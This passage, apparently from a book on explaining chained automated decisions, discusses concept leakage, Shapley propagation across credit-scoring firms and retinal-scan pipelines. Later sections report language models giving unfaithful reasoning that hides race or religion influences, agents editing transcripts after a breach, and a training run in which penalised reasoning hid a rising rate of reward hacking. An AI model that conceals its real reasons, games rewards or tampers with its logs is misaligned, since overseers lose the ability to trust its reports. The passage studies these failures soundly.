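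These models also provide counterfactuals, such as "if the model had not judged the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". Koh and colleagues stress that these counterfactuals describe the model, not the knee. Swelling might help a model predict arthritis without causing the disease. Reducing the swelling would then change the prediction but not the disease.

A more serious problem is that the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem called *leakage*. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether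 it was a 5. They used only pictures of other digits, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two estimates. It was right 69 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected if the estimates carried no hidden information.

This was possible because the estimates were probabilities, which varied slightly with the shape of the digit. The same could happen with a loan. Suppose a network estimates the probability that an applicant has stable employment, and gives 0.9 to people from a rich district and 0.8 to people from a poor one with identical work histories. Both numbers mean "probably stable", but the next stage could treat 0.8 as a reason to refuse. The applicant would then be told she was refused because of her employment, even though her district lowered the estimate.

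Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define leakage precisely in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. It occurs when the learned concept Ĉ tells more about the outcome Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. (They also define leakage between concepts.) One cause is a list of concepts that leaves out something important. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode the spread in its estimate of the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

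The obvious remedy is to train the stages separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Parisini and colleagues say that, by definition, such models cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that favours the remedy. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so the labels carried no information about any image. A model that decides only from its concepts should then do no better than guessing, and the yes-or-no models stayed at or near chance. But one model with a different design remained almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy hardly depended on what its concept labels meant.

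A low leakage score means that a model's concepts carry little hidden information, but the concepts may still not explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a model that scored close to zero because it bypassed its concepts and made its predictions directly from the image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is acceptable because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model that could not leak was right 48 per cent of the time. A model with 500 extra, unnamed numbers was right 73 per cent of the time, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. The two models relied on much the same concepts: for a given species, an average of 4.3 of the first model's five most important concepts were also in the second model's top five.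 Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation is still useful, and sees no good argument for preferring the less accurate model.

That may be right for birds, but it can be disputed when the decision is about a person. The extra 25 percentage points presumably come from the unnamed numbers, so in many cases the named concepts did not settle the answer. An applicant refused in such a case would get a list of concepts that had not decided it. The unnamed numbers could also carry information that a lender is not allowed to use, such as religion. Worries about fairness apply to all neural networks, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga sets them aside, but a bank that uses such a model still has to deal with them. If it wants the extra accuracy, it should at least keep the unnamed numbers separate from the concepts, so that it can check whether those numbers changed the result.

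### A two-stage system for eye scans

Koh and colleagues mention an earlier system with a similar structure. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, described it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). The system analyses three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network turns the scan into a map that labels each point with one of 15 classes, such as a type of tissue or a flaw in the image. A second network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

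Both networks are opaque, but a doctor can inspect the map that the first passes to the second. She can compare the map with the scan and see whether the first network has mislabelled a shadow as fluid. She can't see why the second network classified the case as urgent, though she can form her own view from the same map.

The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5 per cent of 997 patients. The two best specialists, when they too saw only the scan, were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 per cent. A single network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5 per cent, so including the readable map did not reduce accuracy.

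Dividing the system into stages also made a fault easier to find and repair. When De Fauw and colleagues used scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6 per cent, and the maps showed layers of tissue that did not exist. They retrained only the first network, using 152 additional scans, and the error rate on the new machine fell to 3.4 per cent (4 of 116 patients). The second network worked unchanged, so it had probably learned features of the eye rather than of one scanner's images.

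When it announced the results, DeepMind (2018) said that letting clinicians scrutinise the recommendations was key to making the system usable. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* describes how the project later moved to Google Health for further development. But Pearse Keane, who co-led the project, said in an interview with Drew Jones, *The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (2025), that the algorithm was still not in routine use. He explained that experimental code has to be rewritten as a medical device, that regulators want evidence for every type of scanner, and that somebody has to accept legal liability and pay. He did not list opacity as an obstacle. His group went on to build RETFound, a general model trained on 1.6 million retinal images that other researchers can adapt.

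Others have continued to build two-stage systems. *iERM* maps the retina before grading a condition in which a thin membrane grows over it, and outperformed an ordinary single-stage model. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* also found that mapping the scans first may improve results. The better of its two methods only drew the boundaries between layers, while the other replaced each layer with a single colour and so discarded detail. A map that is easier to read may therefore leave out detail the next stage needs, just as a short list of concepts can.

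### Can an opaque stage be treated like a measuring instrument?

A doctor can explain a diagnosis by saying that the patient's temperature was 39 degrees, even though few people know how a digital thermometer works. Perhaps the bank could treat the agency's score the same way. If tests had shown the score to be reliable, the bank would have to explain only how it used the 400. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) takes a similar view of models that even experts cannot fully interpret. It recommends stating explicitly the conditions under which these models are valid and safe, using them only under those conditions, and documenting the limits of what can be explained.

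The retinal system shows why the limits matter. Its first stage worked very well on one type of scanner and very poorly on another. De Fauw and colleagues ran five versions of the network, and the versions' maps differed strongly on the unfamiliar scans, which gave a warning of the problem. An opaque stage whose output shows how uncertain it is is much easier to accept than one that always returns a single number.

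Validation also has to suit how the next stage uses the result. Kieser and colleagues imagine a system that is correct for 93 per cent of pupils, although only 37.5 per cent of those it predicts will fail an exam do fail. The second figure is the one that matters if a school sends those pupils to summer school. Similarly, an error of 20 points in the agency's score would make no difference to an applicant who clears both tests by 100 points, but it could change the outcome for someone who scores 440 when the screen is set at 450.

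The comparison with instruments works best when people can check a reading independently. Suppose the bank uses a neural network to read incomes from scanned payslips. Nobody needs to know how it recognises digits, because the applicant can compare the 2,800 on file with her payslip. A doctor can compare the map of a retina with the scan, or scan the eye again. But no second instrument can measure whether someone will repay a loan next year. Running the agency's model again would not help, because if the applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment, the score will be 400 every time.

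A credit score also differs from a temperature because somebody chose what should count towards it. Deducting 20 points for each credit application is a policy that people can dispute. So the argument is strong for stages that establish facts but weak for stages that weigh them, and the agency does both. It could treat its search for missed payments as a measurement, if applicants can see and correct the result, but it could not treat the formula that turns missed payments into points the same way.

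### What each purpose requires

How many stages an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. To plan, the applicant needs to know how the things she can change affect the final result, so the explanation must cover every stage that could block her application, but it need not show how those stages work internally. If the agency used a neural network, it could run her file with 26 more months since the last missed payment and tell her the score. The bank could then tell her whether that score would pass both tests. She does not need to know why the thresholds are 450 and 640. Trying out cases this way would help her most before she applies, when, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out, an explanation can describe only the general mechanism.

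To correct her data, she needs to see what went into every stage, including the opaque ones, but she doesn't need to know how those stages work. Whether a correction would change the decision can depend on several stages together. If her own last missed payment was 30 months ago, correcting the file gets her past the screen but still leaves her total at 602, which is too low to qualify. The correction is still worth making, because she would then qualify with an income of 3,750 euros a month.

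To challenge a rule, a person needs an explanation of the stage that contains it, the reasons for it, and enough information about the other stages to see its effect. A missed payment counts against the applicant twice, once at the screen and again in the total, and she couldn't learn this from a description of either stage alone. She could also point out that the screen changes the result only for people the bank's own points rule would approve. The bank might answer that these people often default despite their high incomes, and it should then have figures for that group. If the rule is in an opaque stage, she can't dispute how much weight the stage gives each fact, but she can still object to the information it uses if the agency discloses that information.

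Judging whether the process is legitimate requires the broadest explanation. Citizens or a regulator need to know what each stage is for, what information it uses and how the stages combine. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends also telling people which stages are open to inspection and where human discretion enters. An opaque stage that reads payslips need not count against the bank, but an opaque screen is much more troubling because it removes people before they reach the stage that the bank can explain. A regulator who examined only the decisions made at the points stage would find a simple rule applied consistently, and would not see the people the screen had turned away.

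## How can an explanation be carried through a chain of models?

The bank can tell the loan applicant that her credit score accounts for most of the points she was missing, but she would want to know what lowered the score. To answer her, the bank needs an *end-to-end explanation*, which links the facts in her file to the final decision across both stages. A firm that had both models could treat them as one and apply Shapley attribution or LIME to the whole. The bank can't do this if the credit agency keeps its model secret.

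In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) propose a method called G-DeepSHAP to get around the problem. Each firm explains only its own model and passes the results back along the chain, from the final decision to the original facts. The method extends an older technique for passing attributions back through the layers of a neural network.

### Passing the missing points back

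In the loan case without the extra rule about scores under 450, the bank compares the applicant with an approved one who last missed a payment 36 months ago, has made 1 recent credit application and earns 3,000 euros a month.

| | Reference applicant | Loan applicant | Missing points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Months since last missed payment | 36 | 12 | 120 |
| Recent credit applications | 1 | 3 | 40 |
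| Agency's score | 560 | 400 | 160 |
| Monthly income in euros | 3,000 | 2,800 | 8 |
| Bank's total | 680 | 512 | 168 |

As before, the bank assigns 160 of the 168 missing points to the score and 8 to income. It then asks the agency to explain the 160. The agency compares the two files and assigns 120 points to the missed payment and 40 to the credit applications. The bank can now tell the applicant that she was 120 points behind because of the missed payment, 40 because of her credit applications and 8 because of her income.

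The bank adds the score to its total unchanged, so one point of score counts for one point in the total. If the bank changed the score before adding it, the agency would have to convert its points into the bank's. Suppose the bank counted only half the score. The difference of 160 would then lower the applicant's total by 80 points, so each point of score would count for 80/160 = 0.5 points. The agency would report 60 points for the missed payment and 20 for the applications.

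In symbols, let h₁ to hₖ be the models in order, fᵢ(x) the output of the first i models for applicant x, and r the reference applicant. The calculation runs backwards from the last model:

ψₖ = φ(hₖ, x, r)

ψᵢ = φ(hᵢ, x, r) × [ ψᵢ₊₁ / (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(r)) ], for i = k − 1, …, 1.

Here φ(hᵢ, x, r) is how the firm divides its model's output among the model's inputs, and ψᵢ is what those inputs contributed to the final result. The fraction in brackets is the conversion rate. If a model passes on several outputs, each has its own rate, and the firm adds up the results.

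Chen and colleagues prove that the contributions at every stage add up to the same number, the difference between the two applicants' final results:

sum of ψᵢ = fₖ(x) − fₖ(r), for every i.

The total stays the same because the agency's own shares add up to the difference in scores. Dividing them by that difference makes them add up to 1, and multiplying the results by the bank's figure makes them add up to that figure. This works for any number of firms, as long as each uses a method whose shares add up to the difference in its own model's output. In the loan case, the total at the bank's stage is 160 + 8 = 168. The agency's reply splits the 160 into 120 and 40, and 120 + 40 + 8 = 168.

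### A false split also adds up

Suppose the agency swaps the two figures, reporting 40 points for the missed payment and 120 for the applications. They still add up to 160, so neither the bank nor the applicant can find the mistake by checking the sum.

She might well act on the false figures. According to them, having 1 recent application instead of 3 would raise her total from 512 to 632 points, and a raise to 3,000 euros a month would add the last 8 she needs. In fact, those two changes alone would give her a score of 440 and a total of 560, 80 points short. And if the missed payment was really a stranger's, the false split would make it look too minor to dispute. An agency that wanted fewer complaints about its records would therefore have a motive to make this kind of mistake.

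An honest agency can also go wrong if it uses its own reference applicant. Say it compares her with a customer who last missed a payment 24 months ago and has made no recent applications. That customer's score is 520, which is 120 higher than hers, and each factor accounts for 60 points of the difference. To account for the bank's 160 points, the agency multiplies both figures by 160/120 and reports 80 and 80. The sum is right again, but the bank and the agency have compared her with different people.

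This is why Chen and colleagues say that the firms need a consistent set of reference cases. They also recommend averaging over many references and choosing people who resemble the person concerned in characteristics that are hard to change, such as age and gender. When they compared an older man with the general population to explain one model's prediction of his risk of death, his age and gender mattered a great deal. When they compared him with other older men, gender no longer mattered and physical activity mattered more. Choosing similar people is sensible in medicine but risky in lending, because a bank whose model gave women lower scores could compare every woman with other women, and gender would never appear among the reasons.

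### Where the method is only approximate

Both loan formulas only multiply and add, so they are linear. Chen and colleagues show in their 2021 preprint that, for chains of linear models, the method gives the same Shapley values as an analysis of the whole chain. For other chains it is an approximation, which can be far off when, for example, a screen refuses anyone with a score under 450.

| Months since last missed payment | Recent applications | Score | Result of the screen |
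|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 36 | 1 | 560 | Pass |
| 36 | 3 | 520 | Pass |
| 12 | 1 | 440 | Fail |
| 12 | 3 | 400 | Fail |

The top row shows the reference applicant and the bottom row shows the loan applicant. The number of applications never changes the result, so the Shapley value for the whole chain attributes the failure entirely to the missed payment. Passing the result back through the score instead attributes 75 per cent of the failure to the missed payment and 25 per cent to the number of applications, because the missed payment accounts for 120 of the 160 points of difference in score. This method divides the result in proportion to how far each fact moved the score and ignores where the threshold lies.

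A gap also appears when the two applicants have the same score, because calculating the conversion rate would mean dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues set the rate to zero in that case. Suppose the reference applicant last missed a payment 4 months ago and has made 1 application, which also gives a score of 400. The loan applicant gains 40 points on her payment record and loses 40 on her applications, but the agency would report zero for both. This happens even though both formulas are linear, because the proof for linear models cancels the difference in scores, which isn't possible when that difference is zero. Averaging over many reference applicants makes such ties matter less.

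Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased in general and may not satisfy conditions that exact Shapley methods do. For example, two chains that give the same results for everyone could receive different explanations. They therefore consider it more suitable for finding faults in models than for high-stakes decisions, where they suggest exact methods or models that people can interpret directly. But a loan is a high-stakes decision, and credit scoring is their main example of a chain that spans several firms. They argue that the better options are not feasible when firms keep their models secret. This is a reasonable defence for a bank with no power over its supplier, but a weaker one for a regulator, who may be able to examine both models together.

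### The home-loan experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. The task was to predict whether each would repay within two years. The researchers removed a risk score that came from an outside source because it was opaque, which left 22 features.

The researchers built a chain of three models. Simulated fraud and credit models used 3 and 9 of the features, respectively. A simulated bank's model then combined their scores with the remaining 10 features. The researchers explained the results for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, using 100 others as references.

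An explanation of the bank's model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores were extremely important, which would tell an applicant very little. Propagation showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened her oldest account, and the credit score on how long ago she had last fallen behind on a payment.

Surprisingly, a low number of months since the last late payment counted in an applicant's favor in the credit model, the opposite of the agency's formula in the loan case. This is probably because the data use a negative number to mark people with no late payments. Anyone who read the explanation literally would conclude that a recent late payment helps. A lender that saw this feature could investigate it, but an explanation that stopped at "your credit score" would have left it out.

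To check the explanations, the researchers used a kind of comprehensiveness test. They replaced the five features that each method ranked highest with average values and measured how much the prediction changed. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods with access to the whole chain and was several orders of magnitude faster. It also performed much better than LIME and was faster.

These results show that the calculation works on real financial records, but the experiment avoided the hardest practical problems. One team trained all three models, so it could easily use the same references throughout. The experiment therefore did not test whether competing firms would send each other honest figures. The "fraud" model predicted repayment, like the other two. The final model was also weak. Given one applicant who repaid and one who did not, it ranked the one who repaid higher about 68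 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Later methods

*Shapley Chains* (2023) applies Shapley values to *classifier chains*, in which one model's prediction joins the original features as an input to the next model. The method calculates both a feature's direct contribution to the later prediction and its indirect contribution through the earlier one. In the loan case, the missed payment affects the bank's total only through the score. If the bank also deducted 30 points of its own for any missed payment in the past two years, the missed payment would lower the applicant's total by 30 points directly and 120 indirectly, compared with the reference applicant. A letter that gave only one of these figures would understate the payment's effect.

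It can also help to know how much each stage contributed, regardless of the features. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for the stages of a system that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. A language model gives a verdict with written reasons, and a checking stage cancels the verdict if the cited regulations do not support it. A fixed rule can also flag a transaction on its own when a linked wallet has a high risk score. The researchers computed the result for every combination of stages switched on and off, replacing the output of any stage that was off with a neutral one chosen in advance.

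Across 120 cases, the system's average probability of flagging a transaction was 0.587. The fixed rule contributed 0.554 of this, or about 94 per cent, and the language model contributed 0.119. The checking stage contributed −0.087 because it prevented some flags. Someone who read only the written reasons would have attributed the decision to the wrong stage.

But Shapley values for stages can mislead about a single case. In one variant of the system, Chaughule and colleagues let the fixed rule clear transactions as well as flag them. In eight instances, the Shapley value credited this new power with clearing flags that the checking stage had already cancelled. Similarly, if the bank uses its screen, the screen and the points rule would each have refused the loan applicant, so the Shapley value gives each stage half the responsibility, even though the bank never counted her points. Chaughule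 and colleagues therefore report a separate measure of what each stage did in the actual run. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her needs that measure, while the Shapley value is more useful to someone redesigning the system.

This kind of analysis requires less cooperation than dividing the score among its features. The bank could replace the applicant's 400 with a neutral score and rerun its own rules without the agency's help. It would learn how much the score mattered, but not why it was low.

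### How errors grow along a chain

The agency's split in the loan case is exact because its formula is simple. With complex models, firms often have to estimate their explanations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when firms pass these estimates along. Its example is a hiring tool that depends on other firms' products, including one that reads scanned documents and one that predicts the quality of candidates. The tool's developer must explain its results but cannot probe the suppliers' models freely, so it builds on the suppliers' explanations.

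These explanations are local and linear, like those from LIME. They show how much a small change in each input would change a model's output. To combine them, the developer uses the chain rule from calculus, multiplying its own figures by its suppliers' figures. In the loan case, one more month without a missed payment adds 5 points to the score, and each point of score adds 1 to the total, so the extra month adds 5 × 1 = 5 to the total.

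Multiplication also compounds errors. Suppose five models in a row pass on two features unchanged, so the correct figure for each is 1. If every firm overestimates one feature by 10 per cent and underestimates the other by 10 per cent, the combined figures are 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and one feature looks nearly three times as important as the other. Random errors would partly cancel, but Hopkins and colleagues show that the distortion still tends to grow as the chain gets longer.

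Their theorem covers a single line of d models. If e₁ is the expected squared error of the final explanation and e_d that of the explanation from the most distant supplier, then

e₁ ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹ × e_d + K × (1 + C + C² + … + Cᵈ⁻²).

C grows with how strongly each model responds to its inputs and with the size of the firms' errors. K depends on the errors and on the size of the suppliers' explanations. The theorem assumes that:

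- the models are smooth near the case, and the explanations describe very small changes;
- there is a limit to how strongly any model responds to its inputs;
- each firm's errors are random, average out to zero, have the same variance and are independent of the errors further up the chain.

Hopkins and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the length of the chain, but the bound grows exponentially only if C is greater than 1. The table shows the bound's value when e_d and K are both 1.

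| Number of models | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 1,023 |

The bound is also a worst case, and most chains may do better. Hopkins and colleagues prove that some chains reach it, using an example in which every model multiplies all its inputs by the same number.

Some of the assumptions fit lending badly. A threshold at 450 is not smooth, so a local explanation for someone with a score of 400 would assign no importance to any feature, as happens with LIME when its neighbourhood is too narrow. Firms that buy the same data may also make the same mistakes, so their errors may not be independent. The theorem also does not apply directly to G-DeepSHAP, which keeps the total correct at every stage. Errors in G-DeepSHAP affect only how a firm divides the total, but the false split of 40 and 120 shows that they can still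 mislead an applicant.

Hopkins and colleagues also ran a simulation with small neural networks and artificial data in which each case had 12 features. They varied the number of levels in the chain and the number of suppliers that fed each model. In each of 50 trials, they took 100 cases and compared two explanations of each. The end-to-end explanation came from applying LIME to the whole chain, and the chained explanation came from multiplying the models' separate LIME explanations.

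The two kinds of explanation diverged more as chains became longer and as each model had more suppliers. The chained explanations pointed people in different directions, and Hopkins and colleagues found that a person would consistently have to move further in those directions to change the result. A job candidate, for example, might spend an extra year on a qualification when something easier would have been enough.

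The simulation supports the theorem's general conclusion but does not show how large the problem is in practice. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their training conditions were not necessarily realistic. They also used the end-to-end explanation as the standard, but LIME estimated it from only 50 or 100 samples, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in that estimate.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a more pessimistic result for chains constructed to be as difficult as possible. On these chains, a method with a probability ε of misjudging each stage has an expected error of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ over k stages. If ε is 10 per cent, this minimum is 19 per cent for two stages and 65 per cent for ten. Methods can do better on ordinary chains, which lack this structure.

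Hopkins and colleagues conclude that policymakers should either limit the length and width of chains where the law requires explanations, or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as chains grow. Demanding accuracy seems more practical, since a limit on length would forbid some chains that firms can explain exactly. Direct access to the suppliers' models would avoid the problem, but Hopkins and colleagues assume it would usually cost too much, because estimating one explanation can take thousands of queries. In lending, the main obstacle may instead be secrecy, since the agency could run those queries on its own computers.

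### What the firms have to share

For Chen and colleagues' method to work in the loan case, the bank and the agency would have to agree on several things:

- **The reference applicants.** Both firms need data on the same people. The bank's past customers are a natural choice, because the agency has already scored them.
- **The amounts to explain.** For each reference applicant, the bank must tell the agency how many of the missing points it assigns to the score.
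- **The split.** The agency must divide that amount among facts the applicant can recognise, using a method whose shares add up.
- **The versions.** Both must use the models and the file as they were on the day of the decision. If the agency has since updated its model, it would be explaining a different score.
- **The other suppliers.** Hopkins and colleagues point out that a firm generally knows its direct suppliers but not the whole chain. If the bank and the agency both buy data from the same broker, one fact may affect the decision by two routes, and the explanation should include both.

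The bank and the agency do not have to exchange formulas, although an honest split would reveal a formula as simple as the agency's. If the agency refuses to take part, the bank can still report the 160 points for the score and the 8 for income, but it cannot give further detail.

The bank also needs assurance that the split is true. Comparing many cases could expose a false split. If two applicants differ only in that one has 1 recent application and the other has 3, their scores differ by 40 points, which contradicts a split that assigns 120 points to that difference. But a single applicant does not see other people's scores. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, consider such checks infeasible for individual customers and unfair to them. They also warn that a firm that keeps its model secret can decide with one model and explain with another.

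Their solution uses cryptography. The firm first publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that binds it to one model without revealing the model. It then sends a *zero-knowledge proof* with each explanation. The customer can use this proof to verify that the explanation came from the committed model by the stated procedure, without learning anything else about the model. In tests with neural networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

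Yadav and colleagues built the system for LIME and a single model, so it would need adapting to handle splits that pass between firms. It would then rule out the false split of 40 and 120, but it would not correct the agency's records. The agency could prove that its model took 120 points from the applicant for a missed payment even if a stranger had missed it.

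## Can a language model explain its own part in a decision?

The stages discussed so far mostly pass on numbers, and a firm can work out how much each fact contributed to them. A *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can also be a stage in a decision. Unlike with a formula, the bank can ask it for its reasons and get a fluent answer that most applicants can follow, but that answer may not describe what produced the decision.

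### Where language models enter a decision

In the loan case, a language model could summarise the applicant's file for a loan officer, rank her against other applicants, or write the refusal letter after the points rule has been applied. It could also work as an *agent*, a model that uses other software to carry out a series of steps. An agent might request the agency's score, look up the applicant's income, compare the total with 640 and send the bank a recommendation.

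Even a summary can affect the outcome. If it mentions only "a recent missed payment", the officer cannot notice that the record has someone else's date of birth. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested summaries of résumés that differed only in signals of the candidate's race or gender. Changing the gender signals made almost no difference to the summaries. When the race signals changed, the summaries from one model, Mixtral 8x7B, differed measurably in about 17 per cent of the statistical comparisons.

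A person at the next stage may not correct for this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated models that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the preference was moderate, people followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. The college admissions reviewers described earlier, by contrast, seem to have paid little attention to their scores.

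### Reasoning, reasons and logs

Many language models write out *reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its answer, so it can influence that answer. But it may leave out other factors that also influenced the answer.

Reasons requested after a decision have a weaker connection to it, because they come too late to influence it. The model writes a plausible account from the file and the result, as it could for a decision someone else made. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Mayne and colleagues which found that language models cannot reliably produce minimal counterfactuals about their own answers. The changes the models propose are either larger than necessary or too small to alter the result. A model that told the loan applicant to earn 4,000 euros a month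 would make the second mistake, since she would then have only 560 points.

An agent's *log* lists its actions, such as the records it opened and the calculations it ran. The log is often the most useful of the three for finding errors in the data, because it can show, for example, that the agent opened a stranger's payment record. It does not show how much weight the agent gave that record. Its reliability also depends on who keeps it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that agents involved in a security breach had made small changes to about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The log should therefore be kept by software that the agent cannot edit.

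### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

In a common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the hint influences the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 models and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 such cases, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models.

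These rates depend on who or what checks the answers. A second method of judging the same answers raised the best model's rate to 97.6 per cent and lowered another's from 81.0 to 71.9. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models that had used a hint revealed this in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites evidence that training a model only to get correct answers reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. That is unsurprising, since such training rewards a right answer equally whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached it.

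A planted hint is very different from a fact about a job candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used language models to screen real résumés, changing the names to signal a different race or gender. They told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests this worked. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

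Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 résumés on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged either as a factor. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with race or gender, because a small change in wording can change the decision in a borderline case. But the model's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, which would be hard to explain by chance reversals.

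### A sentence about religion

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such influences automatically, in hiring, lending and university admissions. One language model read a sample of applications and suggested facts that might matter. A program then produced two versions of each application that differed in one of those facts, and the model under test decided both. The researchers counted the fact as an unmentioned influence if

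- significantly more decisions changed in one direction than in the other; and
- the reasoning cited the fact in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

The first condition deals with borderline cases, because chance reversals should go both ways about equally often.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

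The table gives some of the other unmentioned influences on loan decisions.

| Version the model favoured | Model | Increase in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| Applicant from an ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Applicant proficient in English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Application in a formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

The exact sizes are uncertain. For about a third of the influences found across all three tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. Arcuschin and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. Strict tests do miss some influences, but reporting only the influences that pass tends to exaggerate their size. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed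 facts for this kind of problem.

A model can also mention a fact without disclosing its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, and in loan cases it dismissed them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts such a dismissal as a mention, so if the background did affect the decision, the test would still treat the model as having been open about it, even though the dismissal was false.

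*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models gave an advantage to female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. An applicant may reveal such traits without stating them. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing changed the answers models gave them on subjects including salaries and government benefits. Removing names from loan applications would therefore not be enough to hide these traits from a model that also read the applicants' letters.

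### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

A company might try to stop a model from using religion by penalising any reasoning that mentions it. An accident at Google suggests what could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high mark without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

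*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

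Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking less than half as many shortcuts as before, when it was probably taking more. Shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the decline in that wording.

This was one run on a different kind of task, but the mechanism could easily apply to lending. The bank can penalise the word "mosque" far more easily than a mosque's influence on the decision. If it rewards reasoning that looks impartial, it may get a model that discriminates as much as before but writes letters that look more impartial. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

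Leaving the reasoning alone is useful even if it is incomplete. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning could reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. Reasoning that mentions something improper can therefore be good evidence of misbehaviour, but the lack of any such mention can be poor evidence that the model behaved properly.

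### Reading what the model does not write

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. If the reasoning leaves something out, researchers may be able to find it in the activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

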